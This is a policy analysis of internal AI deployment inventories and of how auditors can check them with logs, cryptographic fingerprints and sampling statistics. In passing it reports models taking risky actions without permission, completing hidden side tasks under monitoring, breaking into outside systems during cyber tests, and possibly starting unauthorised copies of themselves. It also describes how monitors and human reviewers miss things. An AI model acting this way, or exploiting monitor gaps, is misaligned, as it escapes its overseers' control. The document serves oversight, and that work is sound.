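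According to FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*, the administration replaced several questions about deployment dates with a single one in the 2025 federal form. That may be enough for an agency, but a developer should also give the date of the last human check. In the biology test, an accurate date would show readers that the biologist had stopped re-marking.

The version matters because one product name can cover several models. Anthropic tested multiple snapshots of Opus 4.6, including helpful-only ones, and found that some did better on biology tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. The inventory would record the model family too, which Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose so that outsiders can infer what safety training a model has probably had and trace how one generation influences the next. The family also matters because a grader may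 share the blind spots of a model from the same family.

Readers can use the tools and data field to judge how much damage a model could do. If a grader can only read an answer and return a mark, the only damage it can do is to give wrong marks. A grader that can also write to the results file could change marks that another grader gave. Delaney and colleagues include permissions among their main risk indicators, but only for a developer's riskiest systems.

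The human check needs three parts because a check can fail in several ways. The biologist could be free to overrule the grader and still miss the faulty script, because she sees the same shortened answers as the grader. A careful reader would notice the problem if the entry stated that she re-marks "the answers as passed to the grader".

Tests for a model's failure modes have to match the job the model does. Charnock and colleagues ask how a model scores on evaluations of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Those scores describe the model in general, but a reader of the biology grader's entry would need to know what share of helpful answers the grader misses.

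### Company-wide questions and the four priorities

Several of the 15 example questions in the table by Charnock and colleagues have the same answer for every use in the company. These include which uses the developer prohibits, roughly how many employees can use internal models, and how staff report incidents. A developer could answer these questions once, at the front of the inventory, and keep the entries short.

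Publishing what share of the computing power spent on running models inside a company goes to internally deployed ones could increase competitive pressure. A rival that saw this company-wide share jump might shift its own computing towards automated research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only normalised or high-level figures, or giving the numbers to regulators and to outsiders under confidentiality agreements. An inventory of safety-relevant uses doesn't need this figure, but it could still reveal that an unreleased model exists. A short delay before publication would reduce that problem.

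They also worry that a developer might cite a competitor's weaker governance to justify its own, and they offer no specific remedy. Entries that can be compared across developers would make this excuse easier to use, but would also let a developer with good practices demonstrate them.

For companies that cannot answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues chose four priorities that they thought would bring significant benefit at little cost or risk:

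- **Worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and its planned responses.** Signatories of the EU Code must already report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so it would cost them little to share this privately with California or New York as well.
- **How internal models differ in ability from public ones.** Anthropic's policy already promises risk reports on internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models, and OpenAI's framework covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier.
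- **Safeguards for internal models.** OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents, and Anthropic has committed to central logs that bring worrying behaviour to light. More detail would give outsiders greater assurance and help identify weaknesses.
- **The share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how.** Errors or sabotage that nobody notices could carry over into later models. The share and the method of review would help show where oversight is thin.

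The first two reasons, and part of the third, are about how little effort the questions take and what duties already exist. These are good reasons for a company to start with these questions, but they don't show that the answers would be the most informative. The fourth question has the strongest case because it is based on a way that harm could happen. But it covers only the training pipeline, so a developer could answer it fully without mentioning the script in the biology test. Extending the question to evaluation code would fix this.

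Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the fourth answer may belong in private summaries to regulators, since it could expose gaps in oversight. That would leave the public without the most useful of the four answers. They also acknowledge that developers may do no more than any proposed standard requires.

They considered asking how long each internal deployment had been running but gave this a lower priority, which is reasonable for a general report on internal models. But an inventory needs the dates, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a use began before or after the decision it was supposed to inform.

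### A worked entry for Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6's work on its own evaluation infrastructure is a good test of the form because Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. The table uses the model's system card and the later sabotage report.

| Field | What Anthropic has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | Nothing | An identifier |
| Decision affected | The tests informed the choice of protection level; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided on AI Safety Level 3 | Which tests the model worked on, and so which findings depended on its work |
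| Model and version | Claude Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code | Which snapshot |
| Role | Worked on a tool (debugging and fixing) and produced evidence (analysing results) | What it changed and which results it analysed |
| Tools and data | Claude Code can edit files and run commands; some but not all agents worked in restricted environments | Whether the model could reach test answers, grading code or stored scores |
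| Human check | People review changes to shared codebases, which hold only some research code | Who checked these changes, what they saw, and whether they rejected any |
| Failure modes and tests | The model sometimes took risky actions without permission, and completed hidden side tasks 18% of the time under monitoring | How often its repairs to evaluation code were wrong |
| Dates | A system card dated February 2026 | When the work began and ended, and when anyone last checked it |
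| Reason for change | Nothing | Whether the practice has changed since |

The identifier and reason-for-change fields are empty only because no inventory exists, so these gaps should not count against Anthropic. The role field is the most complete. The other six fields are partly filled, mostly with facts about the whole company or the model in general.

The human check is the weakest of these. Anthropic states that Claude did not commonly do any critical part of the company's research without frequent human participation and review. That is reassuring in general, but staff may have reviewed one repair line by line and accepted the next without reading it. Anthropic also admits that employees who approved Claude Code's commands were poor at catching even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. They had grown less careful because nearly all the commands they saw were harmless.

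The inventory would record which tests the model worked on, because the software around a test can greatly change the result. In one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its usual performance when staff gave it an experimental scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. A bad repair to such software could lower a score just as much, making the tested model look less capable than it is.

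Anthropic partly guarded against this by including every snapshot's scores in its final assessment, so one snapshot's bad run would not have hidden another's ability. But a fault in code that every run used could have lowered all the scores.

Only Anthropic can fill the gaps. It could probably fill most of them from its own records, since software teams normally keep a history of who changed which file and when.

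### Single uses or classes of uses

Uses that need different checks should have separate entries. In the example, Anthropic described debugging, analysis and fixes in a single sentence, but verifying the debugging means checking the code, while verifying the analysis means checking it against the results. These should be two entries, and more if the work affected both the biology and the autonomy findings.

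Splitting every use this way would soon become impractical. OMB had agencies report common commercial tools together and everything else individually. A developer could instead write one entry for a class of uses that share the same decision, role and check, and a separate entry for any use that differs on one of them. Delaney and colleagues similarly allow a developer with several related models in use to report on the riskiest and explain why the argument extends to the others. Any entry for a class of uses should include the same kind of explanation.

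The obvious objection is cost, which Charnock and colleagues did not estimate. They expect most of it to come at the start, when a developer lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports would be cheaper because the developer could reuse its system cards, safety cases and the confidential summaries that California and New York require.

The saving would be smaller for an inventory of uses, since those documents rarely record who checked a particular script. If a developer has 200 entries and staff spend two hours on each every quarter, the work takes 400 hours a quarter, or about ten weeks of one person's time. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford that, but the people who know the answers are evaluation staff, who are already short of time. Delaney and colleagues would reduce the work by letting developers cite recent tests that remain valid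 and reaffirm conclusions that haven't changed. This helps with stable uses but does little for a grader that staff modify every month.

### When to report

Adding the inventory to the system card that developers already publish with most new models would be easiest, but a launch is a bad time to ask for careful records. If a missing entry can delay a release, staff will be under pressure to write something quickly. For example, the staff who used Opus 4.6 to fix evaluation problems under time pressure would have had to write the entry for that use during the same days.

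A rule based on releases would also miss models that are never released. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has no plans to release it. If Model 2 graded safety tests, a rule covering only newly released models would never require Anthropic to list that use. Outsiders learned of the model because Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months.

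Tying reports to releases also suggests that danger starts at release, when the developer may have been relying on the model for months.

A fixed schedule avoids these problems. Charnock and colleagues think it is easier to enforce and verify than reporting whenever there is a significant change, which depends on developers noticing and admitting the change. But 90 days between reports can be too long. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it, and that whole period could have fallen between two quarterly reports.

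Their proposal therefore supplements the 90-day schedule with reports on significant changes. They admit that such changes may be frequent, that companies may rush the extra reports, and that someone still has to define "significant". Delaney and colleagues define it by a change's effect on the safety case. If a change invalidates only part of the case, the developer can update only that part, and small changes such as a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) can wait for the quarterly report.

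That works for a report on dangerous models but not for an inventory. If staff change the biology grader's instructions from "Would this answer help a novice?" to "Could a novice succeed with this answer alone?", the count of helpful answers might fall by half, even though only the wording of the prompt has changed. An inventory should treat a change as significant if it affects the decision, the model version, the model's role, what the model can access, or the human check. A new grading instruction should count as a new version even if the underlying model is the same.

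Developers can write specific triggers. For example, Anthropic listed conditions that would cast doubt on the argument of its sabotage report. One is that a new model is used in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour. Another is that models do nearly all the important work in a critical safety research function, and no expert routinely reviews that work closely enough to spot serious problems. The second condition could be used almost unchanged as a trigger for a new inventory entry.

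A developer should save a dated copy of the relevant entries whenever it makes a safety-relevant decision, such as releasing a model, even if it doesn't publish them until the end of the quarter. Readers could then see what the executives could have known about the grader when they decided. With quarterly publication, though, the public would often see an entry too late to object to the release.

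### The public part and the confidential part

Until the risks are clearer, Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide what goes in the public summary and what only regulators and trusted evaluators see. For the nine fields, the public summary could include the identifier, decision, model family, role, dates and a short reason for change, along with whether a person checks the work and how much of it they check. Exact permissions, grading instructions and detailed examples of failure could stay confidential.

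This protects most trade secrets. A competitor gains little from learning that a model grades biology answers, since the competitor probably uses one the same way, but could learn a lot from the grading instructions. If the use is new, however, the description alone reveals the idea. A developer could delay publishing that entry, but would still reveal the secret eventually.

The security objection is more serious. An attacker who knows which actions a monitor misses can choose those actions, and so could a misaligned model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can fairly freely describe alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, but should be more careful about describing safeguards, which catch violations. So a developer might publish that its monitor caught 91% of simulated attacks, and tell only trusted reviewers what the missed attacks had in common. Sharing such details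 can also improve the safeguard. The same paper describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

Confidentiality offers less protection against a developer's own models. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider that misbehaving AI systems might gain access to what the companies report. Internal agents that already work across a company's files are the most likely to do so. The company would have to store a confidential annex where these agents can't read it. Staff also couldn't use them to draft it, which would be an unusual restriction for companies that now write so much with their own models.

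Anthropic's sabotage report is a working example of the two-part approach. Anthropic redacted text that could help people misuse models, as well as commercially sensitive text when the public benefit did not justify revealing it. It made the redacted text available to its technical staff and planned to give it to some outside reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) lists a version of the report with five additional passages among the nonpublic evidence it received. It also reviewed a revised version dated 3 March and explained how that version differed from the February one.

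An inventory should mark each withheld field as withheld, give the reason for withholding it, and name any outsider who has seen the information. If the field were simply left blank, readers couldn't tell whether the developer was protecting a secret or had no answer.

Developers would still fear embarrassment, since regulators would see the full entry. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers benefit from discovering weaknesses before they cause an incident. That is true, but it may not persuade a company that expects enforcement action now and only a possible incident later.

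### Developers that stop looking

A company that must publish its weaknesses may prefer not to look for them. Charnock and colleagues attribute this concern to METR and suggest that outside reviewers agree to keep their findings confidential, which would make companies less defensive. In an inventory, the concern applies most to the failure modes field. A developer that never tested its biology grader could truthfully write "no known failures", while one that did test it would have to report that the grader missed a quarter of the helpful answers.

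Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is some evidence that companies will publish bad news about themselves. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, lists several unflattering disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also revealed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. The Next Web put that number in its headline, and such coverage could make another company less eager to look for problems. Readers also can't tell from the report how many problems Anthropic never looked for.

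Confidential review reduces the penalty for finding a problem but does not oblige anyone to look for one. The form can help a little by requiring developers to report how many cases they tested as well as the failures they found. The developer that ran no tests would then have to write "tested on 0 cases", while the careful developer would write "missed 60 of 240 helpful answers".

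## How a disclosure can be checked against the developer's records

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly confirm a report on internal models without access to the models and the systems around them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found no independent verification mechanism in the new state laws in California or New York. But using a model leaves records inside the company, and an auditor with access to those records could compare them with the inventory.

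### The records a model use leaves behind

Suppose an auditor wants to check the entry for the biology grader. Five kinds of record could help.

The model access log lists every request to a model, with the time, the account or program that sent it, the model version, and sometimes the full text. One run of the biology test would appear as about 1,000 requests from the same script. The code history lists every change to that script, with the accounts that made and approved it. The history is less reliable for checking whether a model wrote a change, because an engineer who pastes in a model's code may save it under her own name.

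Evaluation transcripts contain the questions, the tested model's answers and the grader's marks, so the auditor can use them to judge whether the marks were right. Compute accounts list which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such accounts for detecting undisclosed training runs. A gap in the accounts could mean the company is misleading its auditors, or only that it has lost track of its own work. These accounts would rarely reveal a grader, because marking 1,000 answers takes very little computing power.

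The papers for a release decision include the staff report, the internal critique, checklists and minutes. If the staff report gives a figure of 18%, the auditor can trace it to 180 marks in the transcripts, to the requests in the access log, and to the version of the script that sent them.

An auditor can check a disclosure against the developer's records only if the model's use was logged. An executive who pastes a safety report into a chatbot on her own phone leaves nothing in the company's records. The records that do exist may be scattered. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities". The company still listed this as a goal in October 2026, so an auditor at that time would probably have had to collect records from many teams.

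### Which record tests which field

The table matches the nine proposed fields of an inventory entry to these records.

| Field | Records that could confirm or refute it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | Earlier inventories, code history | Whether a rebuilt tool is the same use or a new one |
| Decision affected | Staff report, critique, minutes | How much weight the decision-makers gave the result |
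| Model and version | Access log, settings in the code | Whether the model that ran matches its label |
| Role | Code history, transcripts, decision papers | Informal advice from a chatbot |
| Tools and data | Permission settings, logs of files opened and commands run | Access through a route that keeps no log |
| Human check | Dated marks, approvals, overturned outputs | How carefully the person looked |
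| Failure modes and tests | Test results, fresh marking of a sample | Errors that human markers also miss |
| Dates | Timestamps in the access log and code history | Work done outside the logged systems |
| Reason for change | Change requests and messages from the time | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

Dates are the easiest field to check, because several systems record them separately. The model version is also fairly easy to check, but a log may record only the name a program used for the model, not the exact version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build statistical signatures of models to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

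The human check is the hardest to verify. If the biologist marked 50 answers in 25 minutes, she spent an average of 30 seconds on each, which is too little time to read several pages. If she took five hours, the record shows that the answers were open on her screen but not that she read them. She agreed with the grader on all 50, but the grader may have been right every time or she may have copied its marks.

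An auditor could get better evidence by adding 20 wrongly marked answers to the biologist's pile, without telling her which ones they are, and counting how many she corrects. If she corrects 19, she is probably reading carefully, at least that week.

Testing for failure modes can also produce new evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations in all but the most limited kind of audit. To check the grader, an outside biologist could grade 100 answers again herself. She would need the tested model's original answers, not the versions that the faulty script shortened.

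### From entry to record, and from record to entry

An auditor tests accuracy by starting from an entry in the disclosure and looking for the record that supports it. For the grader's entry, that record is the biologist's dated marks on each snapshot of the model.

To test whether a disclosure is complete, the auditor starts from the developer's records and checks that each model use they show has an entry in the disclosure. For example, the auditor can list the findings in the staff report for a release and trace each one back to every model that helped produce it. In the biology test, this would lead to the script's code history and to the model that rewrote the script, a use that has no entry.

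Completeness is harder to test because the inventory doesn't show where to look for omissions, and there is no obvious point at which to stop looking. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem" and note that a small, simple change, such as disabling a safety feature, can have large consequences. Their suggestions include sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and rewarding employees who report omissions.

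Omitting a use also matters more than describing it falsely, because a false entry still reveals that the use exists, so a regulator can ask about it. A developer with something to hide would also do better to omit the use, since a false description could break California's rule on misleading statements.

A developer can search its records in good faith and still miss incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into an outside organisation's systems. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 test sessions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In August, Anthropic realised that it had missed a set of sessions, which contained a fourth break-in from January.

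Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that the gap was discovered while Anthropic was compiling records to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four. The fourth break-in was not among the original 141,006 sessions, so rereading them would not have revealed it. A break-in is also much easier to notice than a script rewritten by a model.

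### A clean sample of 60 decisions

Auditors cannot trace every decision through the records, so they have to sample. If an auditor picks 60 safety-relevant decisions at random and finds no unlisted model use behind any of them, there may still be unlisted use behind some of the decisions outside the sample.

If *p* is the share of all decisions with an unlisted use, the chance that 60 random decisions include none is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. A higher share would produce a sample with none less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can give about 5% as the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.

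Even with this bound, if the company made 400 such decisions in a year, nearly 20 could have an unlisted use, and one of those might be the release of its most capable model. The auditor should therefore examine every major release and sample only the lesser decisions. Lowering the bound to 1% would require checking about 300 decisions and finding no unlisted use, and the company may not make that many.

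The calculation assumes that the auditor drew the sample at random from a full list of decisions. A decision that nobody wrote down cannot be selected. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every unlisted use behind the sampled decisions. If the auditor would notice only half, the bound doubles to nearly 10%. Finally, the company must not know which decisions the auditor will pick while it can still change the records.

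### Estimating the uses on neither list

An auditor can check a sample of decisions to put an upper limit on the share with a missing entry. The auditor can also estimate the total number of uses from the overlap between two separately made lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose the inventory lists 80 uses. A separate team searches the logs without seeing the inventory and finds 50 uses, 40 of which are also in the inventory. The inventory therefore includes 80% of the uses the team found. If it includes the same share of all uses, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. The two lists together contain 90 different uses, so about 10 are on neither list.

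Even when the method's assumptions hold, the plausible range is roughly 90 to 110 because of chance. The lists must cover the same period and use the same definition, and every item on them must be a real safety-relevant use. The auditor must also match the items correctly, which researchers comparing federal records found difficult. If the auditor missed five of the 40 matches, the estimate would rise to 114.

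The estimate assumes that a use on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. A large, well-known grading system is easy to remember when filling in a form and easy to find in a log, while a script that someone ran once is easy to miss in both places. The lists then overlap more than they would if the assumption held, so the estimate is too low.

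Suppose the access log covers only the company's main computing cluster. The search team finds all 50 uses there, and staff have listed 40 of them. The inventory's other 40 entries describe uses on systems without a log. If staff also listed 80% of the uses on those systems, those systems have 50 uses and the whole company has 100. If staff listed only 40%, those systems have 100 uses and the company has 150, with 60 on neither list. In both cases the auditor sees 80 uses in the inventory, 50 found by the search and 40 on both lists, so the estimate is 100.

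A third list, perhaps from staff interviews, would help show whether the first two overlap too much, but it would not find a use that all three missed. An auditor who reports "about 100 uses" should therefore also state which systems the search covered, and treat the number as a probable minimum.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the logs

Both calculations depend on records that the developer keeps and could change before the auditor arrives. Cryptographic commitment removes most of that opportunity. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of its logs now and opens chosen parts of them later:

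1. The developer takes each record, such as one answer with the grader's mark, and adds a long random number to it. It then runs the result through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file that gives it too. Without the random number, an outsider could work out a record as simple as "pass" or "fail" by trying both.
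2. The developer joins these strings in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one string is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last string is the fingerprint of the whole log.
3. The developer publishes the fingerprint and the number of records, with a timestamp from an outside service. The public learns nothing else about what is in the log.
4. Months later, an auditor picks record numbers at random. For each one, the developer hands over the record, its random number and the few neighbouring strings needed to get from that record to the fingerprint.
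5. The auditor repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published fingerprint, the record was in the log on the day of publication and nobody has changed it since.

The proofs are small. To check one record in a log of a million, the auditor needs about 20 neighbouring strings. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was 3 kilobytes.

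*Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, adds a second protection by including in each log record the hash of the one before it, so deleting or inserting a record breaks every later link. The operator can also hide a sensitive value in a record, such as a person's name, and reveal it only if an auditor needs it.

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody altered the record after publication, but not that the record was true. If the biologist stopped re-marking and a colleague made up her marks before the developer published the fingerprint, the false marks would pass every later check. The fingerprint also covers only what the log recorded. When *Mandato* says that an auditor can "verify completeness and integrity without trusting the operator", completeness means only that no record has dropped out of the chain, so an engineer who used a model through some other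 system would leave no gap.

The developer can change a record freely until it publishes the record's fingerprint. Publishing fingerprints quarterly would leave it up to three months to rewrite its logs, while publishing daily would leave it up to a day. The developer might also show one fingerprint to a regulator and another to the public. To prevent this, independent "witnesses" can keep copies of each fingerprint and compare them.

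### Proving which model did the work

Some recent proposals go further and tie each output to a particular model and input. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for evaluating grant applications, a task very like grading a safety test. A public agency runs the model in a sealed part of a processor, which signs a statement of what it loaded and produced. Outsiders can then check that the agency used the approved model, scoring guide and prompt, and that nobody edited the result.

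They can also check that the model evaluated the same file that the applicant submitted. In the biology test, this check would catch the faulty script, because an answer cut off after two pages would not match the original. It would not show whether the grading instructions were sensible or the marks were correct.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an approach that works without a sealed processor. The provider publishes a hash of its model and, for each answer, commits to the numerical scores from which the model chose its words. An auditor then selects some answers at random, and the provider has to produce cryptographic proofs for them. The proofs take a lot of computation, but the provider needs to produce only a few because the auditor chooses the answers after the provider has committed to the scores. Storing the scores takes about 1 kilobyte per token (a word or part of one). If a grader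 wrote 500 tokens on each of 1,000 answers, the scores would fill about half a gigabyte, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

A developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a claim about its private data without showing the data to anyone. Brundage and colleagues consider these proofs promising but think they need more research to become efficient enough to use at scale.

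### How mature the methods are

The underlying techniques are decades old. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) cites work on digital timestamps from 1993 and on secure audit logs from 1997. The techniques also work at very large scale. Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, now protects billions of them, according to *Right to History*.

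Their use in AI is much less mature. *Right to History* claimed in February 2026 that nobody had yet used such logs to audit AI agents' actions at the operating-system level. *Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026), a paper on tamper-evident trails for agents, cites several small projects with similar aims, including one whose developer had announced it on a forum to attract early users. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a working system for recording policy decisions but acknowledges that the system has no public service or witnesses. Without them, outsiders would have trouble telling whether everyone had received the same fingerprint.

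In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that audits using detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin might be possible by early 2027, and tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure by late 2027. Both dates were uncertain and depended on significant investment starting soon.

Anthropic has since built part of what such audits would need. *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety targets, describes a plan to detect attackers who secretly modify a model after training. Anthropic would sign model outputs so that it could attribute them to a specific set of model weights. On 19 October 2026, the company reported a prototype running on its production systems. It had also begun signing all text that passes to and from its models internally, which had already exposed one rare and harmless fault.

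With such a system, an auditor could confirm that the model named in an entry did the work, which is not possible from an ordinary access log. But Anthropic built the system for its own security and has not announced that outsiders can check the signatures. If they cannot, an auditor would have to trust Anthropic's own check.

### When models write or search the records

A model may have written some of the records that an auditor wants to use, such as summaries of transcripts, descriptions of its own code changes, or draft minutes of a release meeting. A fingerprint reveals later changes to a summary, and a signature can show which model wrote it, but the summary may still omit an important transcript.

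Developers also need models to search their records, because no team could read them all. A person reading one transcript a second would need more than 15 years to read 481 million. Anthropic plans to have AI analyse its central records for worrying behaviour by people and models. Using AI this way is probably unavoidable, but it makes the check on models depend partly on a model.

This dependence contributed to the missed break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that Anthropic blamed its "agentic search", in which a model searches the records partly on its own. Anthropic had been in a hurry to publish, and Mynavi News reports that it admitted accepting some of Claude's conclusions without checking them independently.

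The wider search found all four known cases again, but this is weak evidence that it missed nothing. By the same arithmetic as for the 60 decisions, a search that finds four out of four known cases could still be missing up to 53% of all cases. The four were also not a random sample, since Anthropic already knew about them when it widened the search.

An auditor could run a better test by planting realistic cases in the logs. If the model found all of 60 planted cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind would probably be below 5%. Real cases could still be harder to spot, especially if a model had tried to conceal them.

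The developer should also protect the original records from the models. Ordinary software should write the logs as events happen, in a place where no model can edit them, and the developer should publish the fingerprint before any model summarises them. Each summary should link to the full records behind it, so that a person can compare a random sample of summaries with their records and count the omissions.

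The auditor's search should not use the model that helped staff write the inventory. If one model did both jobs, it might miss the same uses both times. The two lists would then overlap too much, and the estimate of 100 uses would be too low.

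## Who can check a disclosure, and with what access

An auditor who could read a developer's logs, code history and decision papers could do most of the checks described so far. Few outsiders had that access in 2026, and most who did had negotiated it with the company they were checking. The terms they accepted determined what they could see and how much of it they could tell the public.

### Outside evaluators who test the model

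Most outside evaluators examine a model, not the company that built it. The developer gives them brief access before release, and they report how the model behaves. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. METR could test the final version and read the model's raw written reasoning. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the results.

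Evaluators often have very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model, received four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for reporting evaluators' working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

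An outside team with its own biology questions could still usefully check a developer's test. If the team found many more helpful answers than the developer did, readers would have reason to doubt the developer's grader. But the team could not see which model graded the answers, or that another model had rewritten the script.

Government institutes have mostly worked in the same way. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. By then, the US centre had been evaluating OpenAI's models in areas such as cyber and biology for more than a year. These institutes answer to governments and do not depend on the companies for business, but a voluntary agreement gives them no right to see what a company prefers to keep private.

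### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The closest precedent for checking how developers use their own models is the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies released models.

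It worked in four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR used a questionnaire to collect companies' claims, and OpenAI later updated some of its answers for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
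3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the draft but had no right to block it.

METR regarded the last step as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some reports for approval. It could publish its own conclusions without the companies' permission, but still needed that permission to publish the confidential evidence behind them.

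METR's *Progress Report* says that agents were doing significant engineering work inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments of themselves but could not make those deployments very hard to shut down.

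The pilot gives a better picture of internal use across the industry than any one company's publications. It is much less useful for checking a particular company's inventory, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR also relied largely on the companies for information about how staff used the models, although it could test the models' abilities itself. If a developer had told METR that "a biologist re-marks the grader's work", METR would have been better informed than most outsiders when judging the claim, but it would still have needed the biologist's marks to verify it.

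METR's report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. An inventory could include a similar statement so that readers know whether the hidden evidence would change the answer. However, METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

METR also disclosed other weaknesses in the pilot. Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave without public notice, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to the main assessment.

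Money is a less direct source of pressure. METR's *Featured Research* page says that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, which customers normally pay for.

### What a reviewer can add

METR has also reviewed individual companies' reports on their own risks. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which relied on several uses of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

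METR was more critical of some of the reasoning. It found that Anthropic's main evidence that the model had limited ability to work autonomously was a survey of the 16 employees mentioned in the system card. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. An outsider could have made this objection from the public documents, but might have assumed that Anthropic had better evidence in private. METR had read the redacted passages and still called the survey the main evidence.

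The review also added facts about a safety-relevant model use, the scoring of Anthropic's training environments. Anthropic told METR privately that the scoring model had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that staff had done a basic check of those and found nothing that made them look more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its concern from significant to minor, but still recommended rewording the grader's instructions to cover more explicitly what each environment rewarded. The grading instructions and the treatment of failed runs both belong in an inventory entry, and the public would have known less about either without METR.

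Opus 4.6's published success rate at hidden side tasks was 18%. In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiments behind this figure had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the report's other experiments.

METR still had to rely on Anthropic's word for these answers. But a specific question is harder to answer with a vague assurance, and METR had enough expertise to tell when an answer was incomplete.

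METR judged all five redactions in the report by their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found them broadly reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. An inventory with a confidential annex would need a similar review, since only someone who has read the annex can tell whether the public version is misleading.

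In November 2026, METR found the public version of Anthropic's August risk report misleading in one respect, after comparing it with the private version and looking at other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

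METR published this alongside a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models for about 11 weeks, and it interviewed staff. The Indian Express reports that the study listed three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had ended between July and October. METR also saw informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

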